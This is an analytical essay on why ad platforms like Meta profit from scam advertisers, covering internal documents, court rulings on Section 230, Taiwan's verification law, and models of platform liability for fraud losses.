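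Even a target in dollars would measure what fraudsters pay Meta, which can be very different from what they take from victims. Suppose two scammers each pay Meta $1 million, but one takes $2 million from victims and the other takes $10 million. Removing either would count equally towards the revenue-share target and, if their ad slots were equally easy to refill, use up the same amount of the revenue limit. A team judged only by those numbers would have no reason to start with the scammer who takes $10 million.

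Meta's staff did have other measures. Stone pointed to goals for reducing user reports of scams, and some documents set out plans to cut scam ads by as much as half in certain markets. These measures come closer to capturing harm, although a $30 loss counts the same as a $30,000 one. It is harder to tell which measure Meta followed when reducing harm would also have reduced revenue.

In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with partner protection. An employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled them, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing a small group of accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, after checking that colleagues in charge of ad growth wouldn't object.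 Stone told Reuters that the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. In the internal document, staff predicted that the advertisers would move to accounts that were still open and that the revenue would likely return.

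## Does anyone intend the result?

Meta's staff chose to protect revenue rather than punish agencies, but the auction formula can favour fraudsters without anyone choosing that result. Whether someone intends the result depends partly on what "intend" means. The table applies four meanings to the managers of a platform that sells ads to F, the fake shoe shop.

| Meaning | In the shoe auction |
|---|---|
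| Wanting fraud | The managers would be disappointed if F began shipping shoes |
| Knowing of fraud and continuing | The managers know that F ships nothing and keep selling it ads |
| Failing to look | The managers suspect that some shops are fake and choose not to check |
| Not foreseeing fraud | The managers built an auction to sell ads and never thought about fake shops |

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished results a person acts to bring about from results they only expect, which he called "obliquely" intentional.

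### The formula, the engineers and the managers

A ranking program has no intentions. If F started shipping every order but kept the same bid and click rate, its auction score would still be $18. F's dishonesty raises its score only by funding a high bid and attracting clicks.

The engineers who first multiplied bids by click rates probably didn't foresee that this would favour fraudulent advertisers. Google's stated aim was relevance, and the new ranking did push irrelevant high bidders down the page. But Edelman's tests showed in 2006 that search ads attracted untrustworthy sites. An engineer who worked on the formula after that could have foreseen the result, although one whose job was to predict clicks might never have seen any data on fraud.

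Managers who saw Meta's internal estimates in 2024 knew much more, but much of it was statistical. Suppose a platform keeps 1,000 advertisers that each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, just below its ban threshold of 95%. If the estimates are accurate and independent of each other, the managers can be practically certain that at least 850 are fraudulent, but they can't be certain about any particular one.

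Records of how Meta set its penalty bids would be good evidence of what its managers want. In the earlier example, a factor of 0.5 left F in the slot and doubled the platform's revenue, while a factor of 0.4 gave the slot to seller A. Managers who chose 0.5 because it earned more would want F to keep the slot, and those who chose 0.4 would want F to lose it.

### Wanting fraud and putting up with it

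The best argument that nobody intended the result is that ordinary business decisions are enough to produce it. Edelman found more untrustworthy sites among ads than among unpaid results on each of the five search engines he compared. Five companies are unlikely to have each decided to seek out dishonest advertisers, but all five sold ads to people who were willing to pay.

Platforms also remove many scam ads, and Microsoft gave up revenue to ban ads for third-party technical support. Fraud can cost a platform money if users stop trusting ads. A Meta spokesman said in November 2025 that users and legitimate advertisers don't want scams and "we don't want it either". The County of Santa Clara quotes this statement in its lawsuit as a false assurance.

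These are good reasons to doubt that Meta wanted fraud. They are weaker evidence about whether its managers knowingly tolerated it, because a company can dislike fraud and still decide that removing it costs too much. If managers had believed that fraud lost Meta money overall, they would have had little reason to limit the revenue that the vetting team could give up, except to protect honest advertisers from the team's mistakes.

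The evidence that Meta knew of the problem is stronger. Meta's staff estimated the revenue from scam ads, compared it with the likely fines, and disbanded the China team after banned ads fell by about half. County of Santa Clara adds that Meta acknowledged a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection in 2022 and, in 2023, laid off a whole team that investigated scams hurting legitimate brands. The county also alleges that Meta decided against verifying every advertiser partly because it feared losing income from its "Verified for Business" badge, which costs up to $349.99 a month.

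If these allegations are right, Meta may have gone from failing to look for the problem in 2022 to knowing about it and continuing anyway by 2024. But the county based its complaint on public documents, including Reuters' reports, so the complaint and the reports are not independent evidence. A trial could also reveal any records Meta has showing that managers rejected some measures because they didn't work or harmed honest businesses.

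### Once the side effect has a price

The false claim in F's ad earns the platform an extra $2 per 1,000 impressions and costs victims $18. A manager who has never seen the victims' losses hasn't weighed them, but one who has seen both numbers and keeps F for the money is treating each dollar that victims lose as worth less than about 11 cents of the platform's revenue.

Continuing a policy that is known to cause harm isn't always wrong. A government can estimate how many people will die on the roads under a speed limit, but it doesn't lower the limit to walking pace, because the same public benefits from travelling faster. A platform can similarly defend keeping some suspected fraudsters to protect honest sellers from wrongful bans. This defence doesn't work for F's extra $2, because the platform receives the money and other people bear the loss.

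But if knowing about fraud makes a company liable, the company has a reason not to measure it. Courts partly address this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid confirming a strong suspicion as if they knew the truth.

### Google and the Canadian pharmacies

Google faced these questions over ads that helped Canadian online pharmacies sell prescription drugs to Americans. In 2011 it forfeited $500 million to end a federal criminal investigation into the ads. The shipments typically broke US law, but the pharmacies were not necessarily fraudulent, since customers could receive exactly what they ordered.

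Google knew as early as 2003 that it was generally illegal for Canadian pharmacies to ship prescription drugs to Americans, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*. It took steps to block pharmacies in other countries from advertising to Americans but continued to accept ads from Canadian ones. It also knew that many of the Canadian pharmacies supplied drugs after an online consultation, without a valid prescription.

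Prosecutors said Google was on notice that many of these pharmacies charged extra because people without prescriptions would pay more. The lax pharmacies could therefore have outbid stricter ones, as F outbids A. From 2003 to 2009, Google's customer support staff also helped some of the pharmacies place and optimize their ads and make their websites more effective.

Google acknowledged in the settlement that it had improperly assisted the advertisers, and it accepted responsibility. *Google to settle drug probe for $500 million* (2011) reports a milder comment to AFP, in which the company said it was "obvious with hindsight" that it shouldn't have allowed the ads. If prosecutors were right about 2003, Google could have seen this at the time. But no court tested their account, and *Google to pay $500 Million Regarding Pharmacy Advertising* (Koustas and Fleder, 2011) presents what Google knew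 as the government's claim.

It is less certain how far up the company the knowledge went. Peter Neronha, the US attorney who led the investigation, said Google's co-founder Larry Page "knew what was going on". He also said the conduct was a corporate decision, not the work of "two or three rogue employees", according to Columbia Journalism Review. Neronha cited documents and emails but would not describe them, because grand jury evidence is secret. The BBC's *Google boss 'knew about' unlicensed pharmacy adverts* called the claims impossible to verify. Google declined to discuss what Page knew, and Neronha had no plans to prosecute him or other executives, according to Fox News' *New Heat for Google CEO*.

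The forfeiture covered Google's gross revenue from the ads and the pharmacies' gross revenue from American customers, so Google gave up more than the ads had brought in. Meta, by contrast, expected fines well below its revenue from scam ads. Google had already tightened its rules in 2009, after learning of the investigation, by requiring online pharmacies to obtain a certification that Canadian ones could not get.

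### Who created the ad?

Neronha, now Rhode Island's attorney general, is suing Meta over scam ads. Unlike in 2011, he faces Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of content someone else provided. It doesn't limit federal criminal law, but it blocks many civil claims by victims and states.

A platform loses this protection if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has held that a platform helps develop illegal content if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal.

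On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg in California applied this test to two lawsuits against Meta and reached opposite results. Both concerned pump-and-dump schemes, in which scammers persuade people to buy a cheap stock and then sell their own shares at the inflated price. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would support a case, so neither ruling established what Meta had done.

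In *Bouck*, investors who had lost money alleged that Meta's tools helped make the ads. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes three of these tools. Flexible Format chooses which of an advertiser's images to show and how to lay them out. Dynamic Creative combines the advertiser's pictures, text and buttons in new ways. Advantage+ Creative uses AI to generate new text and images. Seeborg ruled that Section 230 didn't protect Meta if its software had written some of the false statements. He cited Horwitz's test ads, in which Meta's software had invented the "proven system".

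In *Suddeth*, two Florida financial advisers complained that scammers had used their likenesses in ads, and argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified those ads. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He held that Section 230 applied because the scammers had chosen the lie and Meta's tools for spreading it were neutral.

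Together, the rulings leave most of the process by which fraudsters win auctions under Section 230's protection, because the auction score and delivery optimization determine who sees an ad without changing its wording. In the earlier examples, matching a scam ad to susceptible people increased sign-ups tenfold, while having more AI-written versions to choose from added only about 6%. Yet under these rulings, only the writing would expose the platform to liability.

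Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that Section 230 should also cover the AI tools because they work the same way whether or not the advertiser has an unlawful purpose. That is a good argument against inferring that Meta wanted fraud, but it is less persuasive about authorship, since a tool can treat every advertiser alike and still write a false sentence that the advertiser never supplied.

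### When does a company know?

The investors in *Bouck* also had to show that Meta knew about the fraud it was allegedly helping. In California, the defendant must know of the particular wrong that injured the plaintiff; knowing that scams are common on a platform isn't enough.

Seeborg found a possible link in Meta's review of the ads. One ad appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist, promoting a free trading group that promised daily returns of 30–40%. He called the ads "facially ridiculous" and said that if they had passed Meta's review, a jury could infer that Meta had actual knowledge. Meta replied that software did the reviewing. Seeborg wrote that Meta couldn't use the fact that a program did the first check to claim ignorance.

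Tushnet objects that Meta didn't have specific knowledge, and that the ruling penalizes it for using automated review instead of no review. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the judge gave too little thought to when a machine "knows" something and whether handing review to software is wilful blindness.

Meta's fraud scores could make that question easier to answer. If its software estimates a 90% chance that an advertiser is fraudulent, the company has an estimate about that advertiser as well as about scams in general. People also set the ban threshold at 95%, and so decided that a score of 90% would not lead to a ban. Whether such an estimate counts as actual knowledge is a harder legal question, but a company that charges the advertiser more because of the score can't easily claim that it knew nothing.

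The investors never got to test this at trial. In June 2026, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 law that blocks many state-law class actions alleging that false statements led people to buy securities. To get past Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta helped write the false statements, which made their case a securities claim. If they had instead said that Meta's statements didn't affect their purchases, their claims would have failed for that reason.

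In July, another judge dismissed two similar suits on the same ground. The suits involved nearly $30 million in losses, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Florida advisers revised their complaint but dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation happened only in WhatsApp chats. At a hearing in August, the judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

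Meta has also won other cases. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026) reports that in April the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Rohingya refugees, who said that Facebook's design encouraged content inciting violence in Myanmar. In June, a federal judge dismissed a case about fraudulent property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

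An earlier suit, by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, has lasted longer. Scammers had used his likeness in cryptocurrency ads, and in 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the case. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* reports that it has reached discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Goldman told the newspaper he considers the Forrest and *Bouck* rulings outliers.

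In September, three more users sued Meta in San Francisco. They say that ads led them to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to send money or cryptocurrency to digital wallets. They don't appear to have bought shares, so they may avoid the securities law that ended *Bouck*. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) reports their allegation that Meta knew that its AI tools helped to create misleading ads, or should have known, which would cover Meta failing to check.

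### Suing over Meta's own promises

Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over what Meta itself said. Christopher Calise and Anastasia Groschen, who sued in 2021, say that Meta promises in its terms of service to act against harmful content. According to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, they also allege that Meta sought out Chinese advertisers while knowing that 30% of them broke its rules, and that it told employees to ignore violations.

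In September 2025, Judge Jeffrey White allowed their claims for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed. He also found Meta's disclaimer of liability for other people's ads "unconscionable", as MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads* reports. But six months later, in *Bouck*, Seeborg read Meta's terms as rules for users that didn't oblige Meta to do anything.

The Ninth Circuit is now considering White's ruling. In January 2026, White certified the question whether the terms bind Meta to fight scam ads (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Terms of Service Question in Scam Ad Suit*, 2026). The users argue that Meta acted in bad faith by knowingly letting scammers stay in order to profit (Dinzeo, *Facebook users urge US appeals court to revive scam-ad contract claims*, 2026). Meta replied in September that its terms don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading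 content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). A promise to take appropriate action against known scammers would be much narrower than a promise to keep all misleading content from users.

Governments and a consumer group are suing under consumer-protection laws, largely over Meta's assurances that it fights scams.

| Who is suing | Filed | Latest reported position |
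|---|---|---|
| US Virgin Islands | December 2025 | Meta wants the case dismissed and evidence-gathering halted; a ruling was pending in September 2026 |
| Consumer Federation of America | April 2026 | Meta asked for dismissal in June; the federation opposed this in July |
| Santa Clara County | May 2026 | Meta said it would fight the case |
| Rhode Island | October 2026 | Meta calls the case "unfounded" and says it will fight |

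The US Virgin Islands makes the strongest accusation of intent, alleging that Meta "knowingly and intentionally exposes its users to fraud and harm" (Reuters, *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams*, 2025). But it says Meta does this to increase engagement and revenue, which is different from wanting people to be cheated. The suit also covers alleged harm to children (Simon, *Meta Seeks to Halt USVI Discovery Even After $18B Settlement*, 2026).

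The Consumer Federation of America is suing Meta in Washington, D.C., on behalf of Facebook users there. It wants damages, the profits it says Meta made illegally, and an order to change Meta's practices (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). According to the federation's Winters, Meta argues that its terms of service rule out the suit and that Section 230 protects it. The federation replies that Section 230 isn't "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026).

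Rhode Island alleges more than one kind of intent. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, accuses Meta of knowingly using personal data to help advertisers target vulnerable people, and of turning "a blind eye" to fraud. In *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026), Meta's spokesman, Stone, said that Neronha had refused to discuss the company's protections and that the lawsuit ignored much of what Meta does against scams.

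A suit based on a platform's own assurances can still be dismissed. In September 2026, a federal judge in California applied Section 230 to a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe, although the plaintiffs may try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. If the claims against Meta go ahead, the plaintiffs may not need to prove that it wanted fraud. Santa Clara County relies on California's False Advertising Law, under which it could win by showing that Meta should have known its assurances were misleading, even if nobody there knew about a particular scam.

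## What happens when the law changes who may advertise or who pays for losses?

If platforms keep fraudulent advertisers because doing so is profitable, they should behave differently when a law makes it expensive. Several governments have tested this since 2023, some by requiring platforms to verify advertisers and others by changing who pays for losses from fraudulent ads.

### Taiwan's threat

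After a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law in 2023 ordering social media platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. According to internal documents that Horwitz reviewed, Meta asked for more time and got it, but months later it still hadn't satisfied the regulators. In 2024 the regulators required Meta and other large platforms to verify every advertiser, and told Meta it would have to pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad it ran.

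Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying the law. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

The potential fines were large compared with Meta's revenue in Taiwan. According to the documents, before the new rules about 18% of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke the company's own rules on false claims or banned products. That implies total revenue in Taiwan of about $1.9 billion a year. Fines on 1,900 ads would have cancelled out a year's revenue from the rule-breaking ads, and fines on about 10,600 would have cancelled out all its revenue there. Meta removed over 3.1 million scam ads in Taiwan in the first half of 2026, according to King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026).

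Taiwan has collected very little in fines. Focus Taiwan's *MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act* (2025) reports that the first fine, about $33,000, was for failing to disclose who had commissioned and funded two Facebook ads. Meta's fines for 2025 totalled about $590,000 for four violations. The threat of fines therefore changed Meta's behaviour, rather than the amount collected, as the economic account predicts. The documents also record the staff's reasoning, which is better evidence than the timing alone.

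### A fall of 96% or 29%?

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter rules had cut the rate of investment scam ads by 96% and of ads impersonating someone by 94% over a year. In Meta's own tests, the immediate effect was much smaller, with verification reducing scam ads by as much as 29% in the markets that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore.

Both may be right, because Meta measured the immediate effect of verification, whereas the ministry's figures cover a year in which Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms and opened a portal where citizens could report them. The Ministry of Digital Affairs also says that platforms use the fraud patterns it reports to train their own detection systems. Platforms had reason to act quickly on reports, since under rules the ministry proposed in 2024 they could be fined up to NT$25 million (about $780,000)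 for leaving a fraudulent ad up more than 24 hours after the government notified them, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

The ministry's figures also cover only two kinds of scam. King of Computer Media reports that "one-page" shopping scams, fake shops with a single sales page, rose by 733% in the first half of 2026, though possibly from a small number. F, the fake shoe shop, would belong to this group, so figures showing a fall in investment scams would not cover it.

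Verification can't stop all problematic advertising, because some verified advertisers also break the rules. One of Meta's analyses found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that compares totals, removing every unverified advertiser would have cut problematic advertising by only two-thirds.

An identity check also deters small fraudsters more than large ones. With the false claim in its ad, F keeps $10 per 1,000 impressions. If a forged or rented identity costs $500, F needs 50,000 impressions to recover the money, or half a day at its usual 100,000 a day. A scammer whose accounts usually last an hour would give up. F would carry on, but it would need another identity after each ban.

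Victims may have benefited. mashdigi's *Meta removed 7.8 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan* reports that losses from fake investments fell by 70%. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from other changes, and it doesn't show what happened outside Taiwan.

### Where the blocked ads went

Meta's experiments showed that many of the ads blocked in Taiwan ran elsewhere instead, which is called displacement. Scammers often advertise in several countries at once, and when one country is closed to them, Meta's software shows their ads more often in the others. According to a document from March 2025, the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and the harm would move too.

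Suppose a scammer spends $800 a day on 100,000 impressions, split equally among Taiwan and four other countries. The scammer refuses to be verified, and the software spends the whole budget wherever the ads can still run.

| Per day | No country verifies | Only Taiwan verifies | Four countries verify | All five verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions in Taiwan | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impressions in each country that doesn't verify | 20,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 | none left |
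| Total impressions | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Platform receives | $800 | $800 | $800 | $0 |

Taiwan's law would stop the scam ads in Taiwan, but the software would show them to viewers in other countries instead. Fraud worldwide would probably still fall slightly, because the software had chosen the Taiwanese viewers for their likelihood of responding, and their replacements would respond a little less.

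Displacement also makes such laws hard to evaluate. A researcher might compare Taiwan with a neighbour without such a law, to allow for worldwide trends. But scam ads in the neighbour have risen by 25% because of Taiwan's law, so the comparison would make the law look more effective than it was.

The table also helps explain why Meta could accept verification in a few small markets but not everywhere. Horwitz reports that verification cost Meta little in those markets because it recouped much of the lost revenue elsewhere. If every country required verification, Meta would have nowhere to move the ads. A strategy document from mid-2024 called worldwide verification a "black swan", meaning an improbable catastrophe.

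A country that acts alone protects its own residents at its neighbours' expense, which gives the neighbours a reason to follow. Meta's staff warned in briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg that if enforcement in one place made fraud worse in others, regulators in those other places would probably crack down too. Neither Reuters nor Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, could establish whether Zuckerberg saw the notes.

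### One ad, two countries

When Horwitz placed his test ads for an invented cryptocurrency business, Meta's system did not let him choose Taiwan or Singapore, which require verification.

Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026) describes a later test in which a reporter tried to run a Facebook ad hinting at returns of 10% a week in both Britain and Australia. Meta risks fines of up to A$50 million (about $35 million) in Australia if it fails to detect scams, but risks no fine in Britain for a paid scam ad. In both countries, Meta asked whether the ad was for financial services, and the reporter left the box unticked. The ad ran in Britain, but in Australia Meta blocked it and asked for proof that the regulator had authorised the advertiser.

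Meta said it had improved its process in Australia but didn't explain how. One ad in each country is a very small test, so the outcome could have been luck. But if the result is typical, Meta already has software that can detect such ads and applies it more strictly where a failure is expensive.

Verification has not solved the problem in Singapore. The country's Ministry of Home Affairs told Reuters in 2025 that Meta's products had "persistently been the most common platforms used by scammers". The ministry planned to broaden the verification rules and, in some cases, require facial recognition to stop scammers from impersonating public figures. Checking advertisers' identities does not stop scams that begin with a free post or a message.

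### Britain's check on financial advertisers

Britain relied on voluntary promises. In June 2021, Google announced that it would require financial companies to get approval from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), before advertising to people in Britain. The FCA had issued 1,200 warnings in 2020 about scams that fake companies advertised on social media, twice as many as in 2019, according to Insurance Journal (2021). It had been asking for the change and welcomed it, but said a permanent solution required legislation.

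This check covers whether the advertiser has permission to sell what it is advertising, as well as who it is. A fraudster with a genuine passport could pass an identity check but would fail this one unless it impersonated a company on the FCA's register. The check works only for licensed trades, so it would not affect F, because nobody needs a licence to sell shoes.

Google says in *Continued investment in measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK* that the policy led to a "pronounced decline" in reports of ads for financial scams, but it gives no figure. Seers (2024) reports that the FCA criticised Google in October 2024 for still running ads from unauthorised companies.

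Meta made a similar promise in 2022. The FCA tested it for a week in November 2025 by looking for ads for currency trading and contracts for difference, which are high-risk bets on the price of an asset. It found 1,052 ads from advertisers it had not authorised, and it had already reported the advertisers behind 56% of them to Meta. In April 2026 the FCA found another 1,267 illegal financial ads on Meta's platforms, which had reached at least 2.3 million British accounts. Two-thirds came from companies or people on the FCA's public warning list.

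Neither count shows what share of Meta's financial ads are illegal, and an unauthorised seller isn't necessarily a fraudster. The repeat offenders are more telling, because Meta only needs to check names against a list to catch an advertiser the regulator has already named, at least until the advertiser changes its name. It doesn't have to estimate a probability and risk banning an honest business, as it does with an unknown scammer. Meta told Reuters that it acts on the vast majority of reports within days.

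Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, but the part covering paid scam ads won't take effect until at least 2027. Ofcom, the regulator that will enforce it, blamed the delay partly on a legal challenge. The Financial Conduct Authority has no power over Meta. It can act against the advertisers, but many are abroad.

### What verifying everyone would cost

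Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90%. No law required it to do this worldwide, which suggests that platforms sometimes act without being forced to. In the EU, its identity checks now cover more than 98% of the ads people see, according to Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe*. Google decided in June 2026 to extend its checks on financial advertisers to the 24 EU and neighbouring countries that didn't have them, bringing the total to 42 countries, according to PPC Land's *Google expands financial ad verification to 24 EU and EEA countries*.

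Meta considered following Google. Its staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to carry out, and that lost ads would reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion a year at 2024 revenue. That is close to the $7 billion a year that Meta earned from higher-risk scam ads, so scam ads may have accounted for much of the potential loss. Some would also have come from honest advertisers who didn't want to complete the check.

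A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per advertiser. That is a tenth of a day's profit for seller A, which would keep $200 a day, but it is more than a platform would receive if it checked someone who wants to spend $15 advertising a school fair.

According to the documents, Meta could introduce advertiser verification in any country in less than six weeks. Instead it adopted a "reactive only" stance, accepting universal verification only where lawmakers required it. An internal playbook set out how to delay such requirements. A year before an expected law, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme and ask for time to let it work. After six months it would verify "new and risky" advertisers, and if the government still insisted on universal verification, it would seek an extension.

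Meta had cleaned up the results of ad-library searches in Japan, and Japan did not impose the rules Meta feared. In Hong Kong, Meta helped regulators draft a voluntary charter. One of Meta's lobbyists said the charter introduced no new commitments. The regulators involved told Reuters that they had no authority to impose verification themselves.

In November 2024, staff also discussed volunteering to verify all advertisers, partly so that Meta could set its own timetable and definitions. They planned to announce this in early 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it.

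Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside other tools with more impact. He said Meta had rejected the verification company because its process was too slow, not because of the price. Meta's 29% figure supports his point that verification is not a complete solution. But a measure that removed even a fifth of scam ads would be valuable, and staff described such checks in their documents as "commonly understood to be effective".

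### How far has Meta got?

In March, Meta (2026) set a goal of getting 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026. The share was 55% at the end of 2024 and 70% in 2025. Meta said the remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop.

Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said that 50% of Meta's advertisers were verified. This latest figure is a share of advertisers, while the earlier 70% was a share of revenue, so the two don't show a decline. Large advertisers are more likely to be verified, so half of advertisers could easily bring in 80% or 90% of revenue.

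A verification target based on revenue can leave a lot of room for fraud. Meta could in principle get 90% of its revenue from verified advertisers without verifying a single scammer, because the other 10% is about $20 billion for 2025, more than the $16 billion its staff expected from scams and banned goods in 2024. Whether it does better in practice depends on how well it judges which advertisers are low-risk, and a fraudster can pose as a low-risk business such as an ice cream shop.

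Meta has also been extending its checks country by country. In India, it began in 2025 to ask investment advertisers for their registration with the securities regulator. In Thailand, its new rules cover only advertisers who meet its risk criteria (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). The rules apply to these advertisers' worldwide campaigns if they reach people in Thailand, but the advertisers can still avoid the check by excluding the country.

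### Moving the losses

Governments can also leave platforms to decide whom to check and change who pays for mistakes. Four places have chosen different versions of this.

| | Who pays | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The victim's bank and the bank that received the money, half each, up to £85,000 a claim | In force since October 2024 |
| European Union | Banks, when a fraudster posed as the bank; a platform must repay the bank if someone had told it about the scam and it left the content up | Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 |
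| Australia | Banks, telecoms companies and platforms that fail in their duty to prevent scams | Parliament passed the law in February 2025; it applies once the government designates each sector |
| Brazil | Platforms, for illegal paid ads, unless they prove they acted diligently and promptly | Supreme court ruling in June 2025 |

The British rule covers bank transfers and does not change the ad auction. If F's victims paid by transfer and their banks refunded them, F would still have the money, and the platform would still earn $8 per 1,000 impressions. The $18 loss would fall on the banks instead of the victims. The banks would then have a reason to stop suspicious payments, which would lower F's conversion rate, but they would have to stop more than 55% of them before F lost the slot to A. Losses from such transfers rose 19% after the refund rule took effect, according to UK Finance. The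 rule did not reverse the trend, though losses might have risen faster without it.

The EU agreement would make some platforms pay for losses, but only after a warning. If nobody reports F's ad for ten days, F will have cheated about 370 people, and the platform will owe nothing if it removes the ad promptly once it is reported. This gives platforms a good reason to answer complaints but little reason to screen new advertisers. However, the agreement also requires financial advertisers to show the largest platforms that they are authorised.

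Complaints can still get many ads removed. Debunk.org credits its 2025 reports with the removal of 5.9 million ads. These were linked to 26,255 Facebook pages, according to SecurityBrief UK, or about 225 ads per page. People must have seen many of the ads before the pages came down.

Brazil's court went further by presuming that a platform is liable for an illegal ad it was paid to show, even if nobody has complained. Treating paid ads differently from ordinary posts makes sense, since a platform sells each ad and has a chance to check it before showing it.

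An internal Meta analysis estimated that rules making the company liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion.

### How much of the loss should a platform pay?

Economists usually want whoever causes harm to pay for it, which would make F liable rather than the platform. That doesn't work if F has vanished. The economists Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier have modelled a platform that hosts both safe and harmful companies. If the harmful companies can pay for the damage they do, the platform need not be liable. If they can't, making the platform liable gives it a reason to deter them by charging more, and to spend money on finding and removing them. It may be best to make the platform pay for only part of the loss.

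In the shoe auction, the platform gains $2 by keeping F, while victims lose $18. It would therefore earn more by removing F if it had to pay more than about 11% of those losses.

With penalty bids, the platform could charge F the most it can afford and collect almost $18 instead of $8. It would then keep F unless it had to pay more than two-thirds of the losses. A law that made platforms pay half the losses would therefore lead a platform with ordinary prices to remove F, but not one with penalty bids.

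So far the platform has known that F is a fraud. When it isn't sure, liability can also drive out honest advertisers. Suppose a new shop's ads would earn the platform $2 more per 1,000 impressions than the next advertiser's. If the shop is honest, it and its customers gain another $8. If it is fraudulent, victims lose $18. Counting everyone except the fraudster, the platform should reject the shop if the probability of fraud is above

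$10 ÷ ($10 + $16) = 38%.

The $10 is what an honest shop's ads are worth to everyone, and the $16 is the victims' loss minus the platform's extra $2. The platform's own threshold depends on how much of the loss it has to pay.

| Share of losses the platform pays | Platform rejects the shop if the probability of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | never rejects |
| 20% | 56% |
| 29% | 38% |
| 50% | 22% |
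| 100% | 11% |

Full liability leads to over-removal here. The platform rejects a shop that has an 80% chance of being honest, because it would pay for all the harm the shop might do but receive only $2 of the $10 in benefits. The right share of liability in this example is 29%, but a lawmaker wouldn't know these numbers, and they would differ for every kind of advertiser.

Cheap, accurate checks reduce the problem. Suppose the shop has a 20% chance of being fraudulent and wants a million impressions, and a $20 check would reveal whether it is fraudulent. Under full liability, the platform would lose an average of $1,600 by accepting the shop unchecked, earn nothing extra by rejecting it, and earn an average of $1,580 by checking first, so it would check. With no liability, the platform would earn $2,000 by accepting the shop unchecked, so it would skip the check.

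If a smaller shop wanted only 5,000 impressions, the platform could earn at most $10 from it and would turn it away rather than spend $20 checking it. Full liability could therefore limit advertising to businesses big enough to be worth checking. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting platforms from liability if they carry out a specified check, but a platform would then have no reason to investigate further, even if it suspected that a fraudster had passed.

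The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on illegal content online, is cautious for the same reason. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain in *The EU Digital Services Act* that the law protects platforms from liability under certain conditions, which reduces their incentive to remove lawful content for fear of liability. Its general rules on illegal content also cover ads and include safeguards against arbitrary removal.

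### The European Commission's case against Meta

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to do either for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission, which began its investigation in April 2024, found that millions of deceptive ads had produced billions of impressions in the EU.

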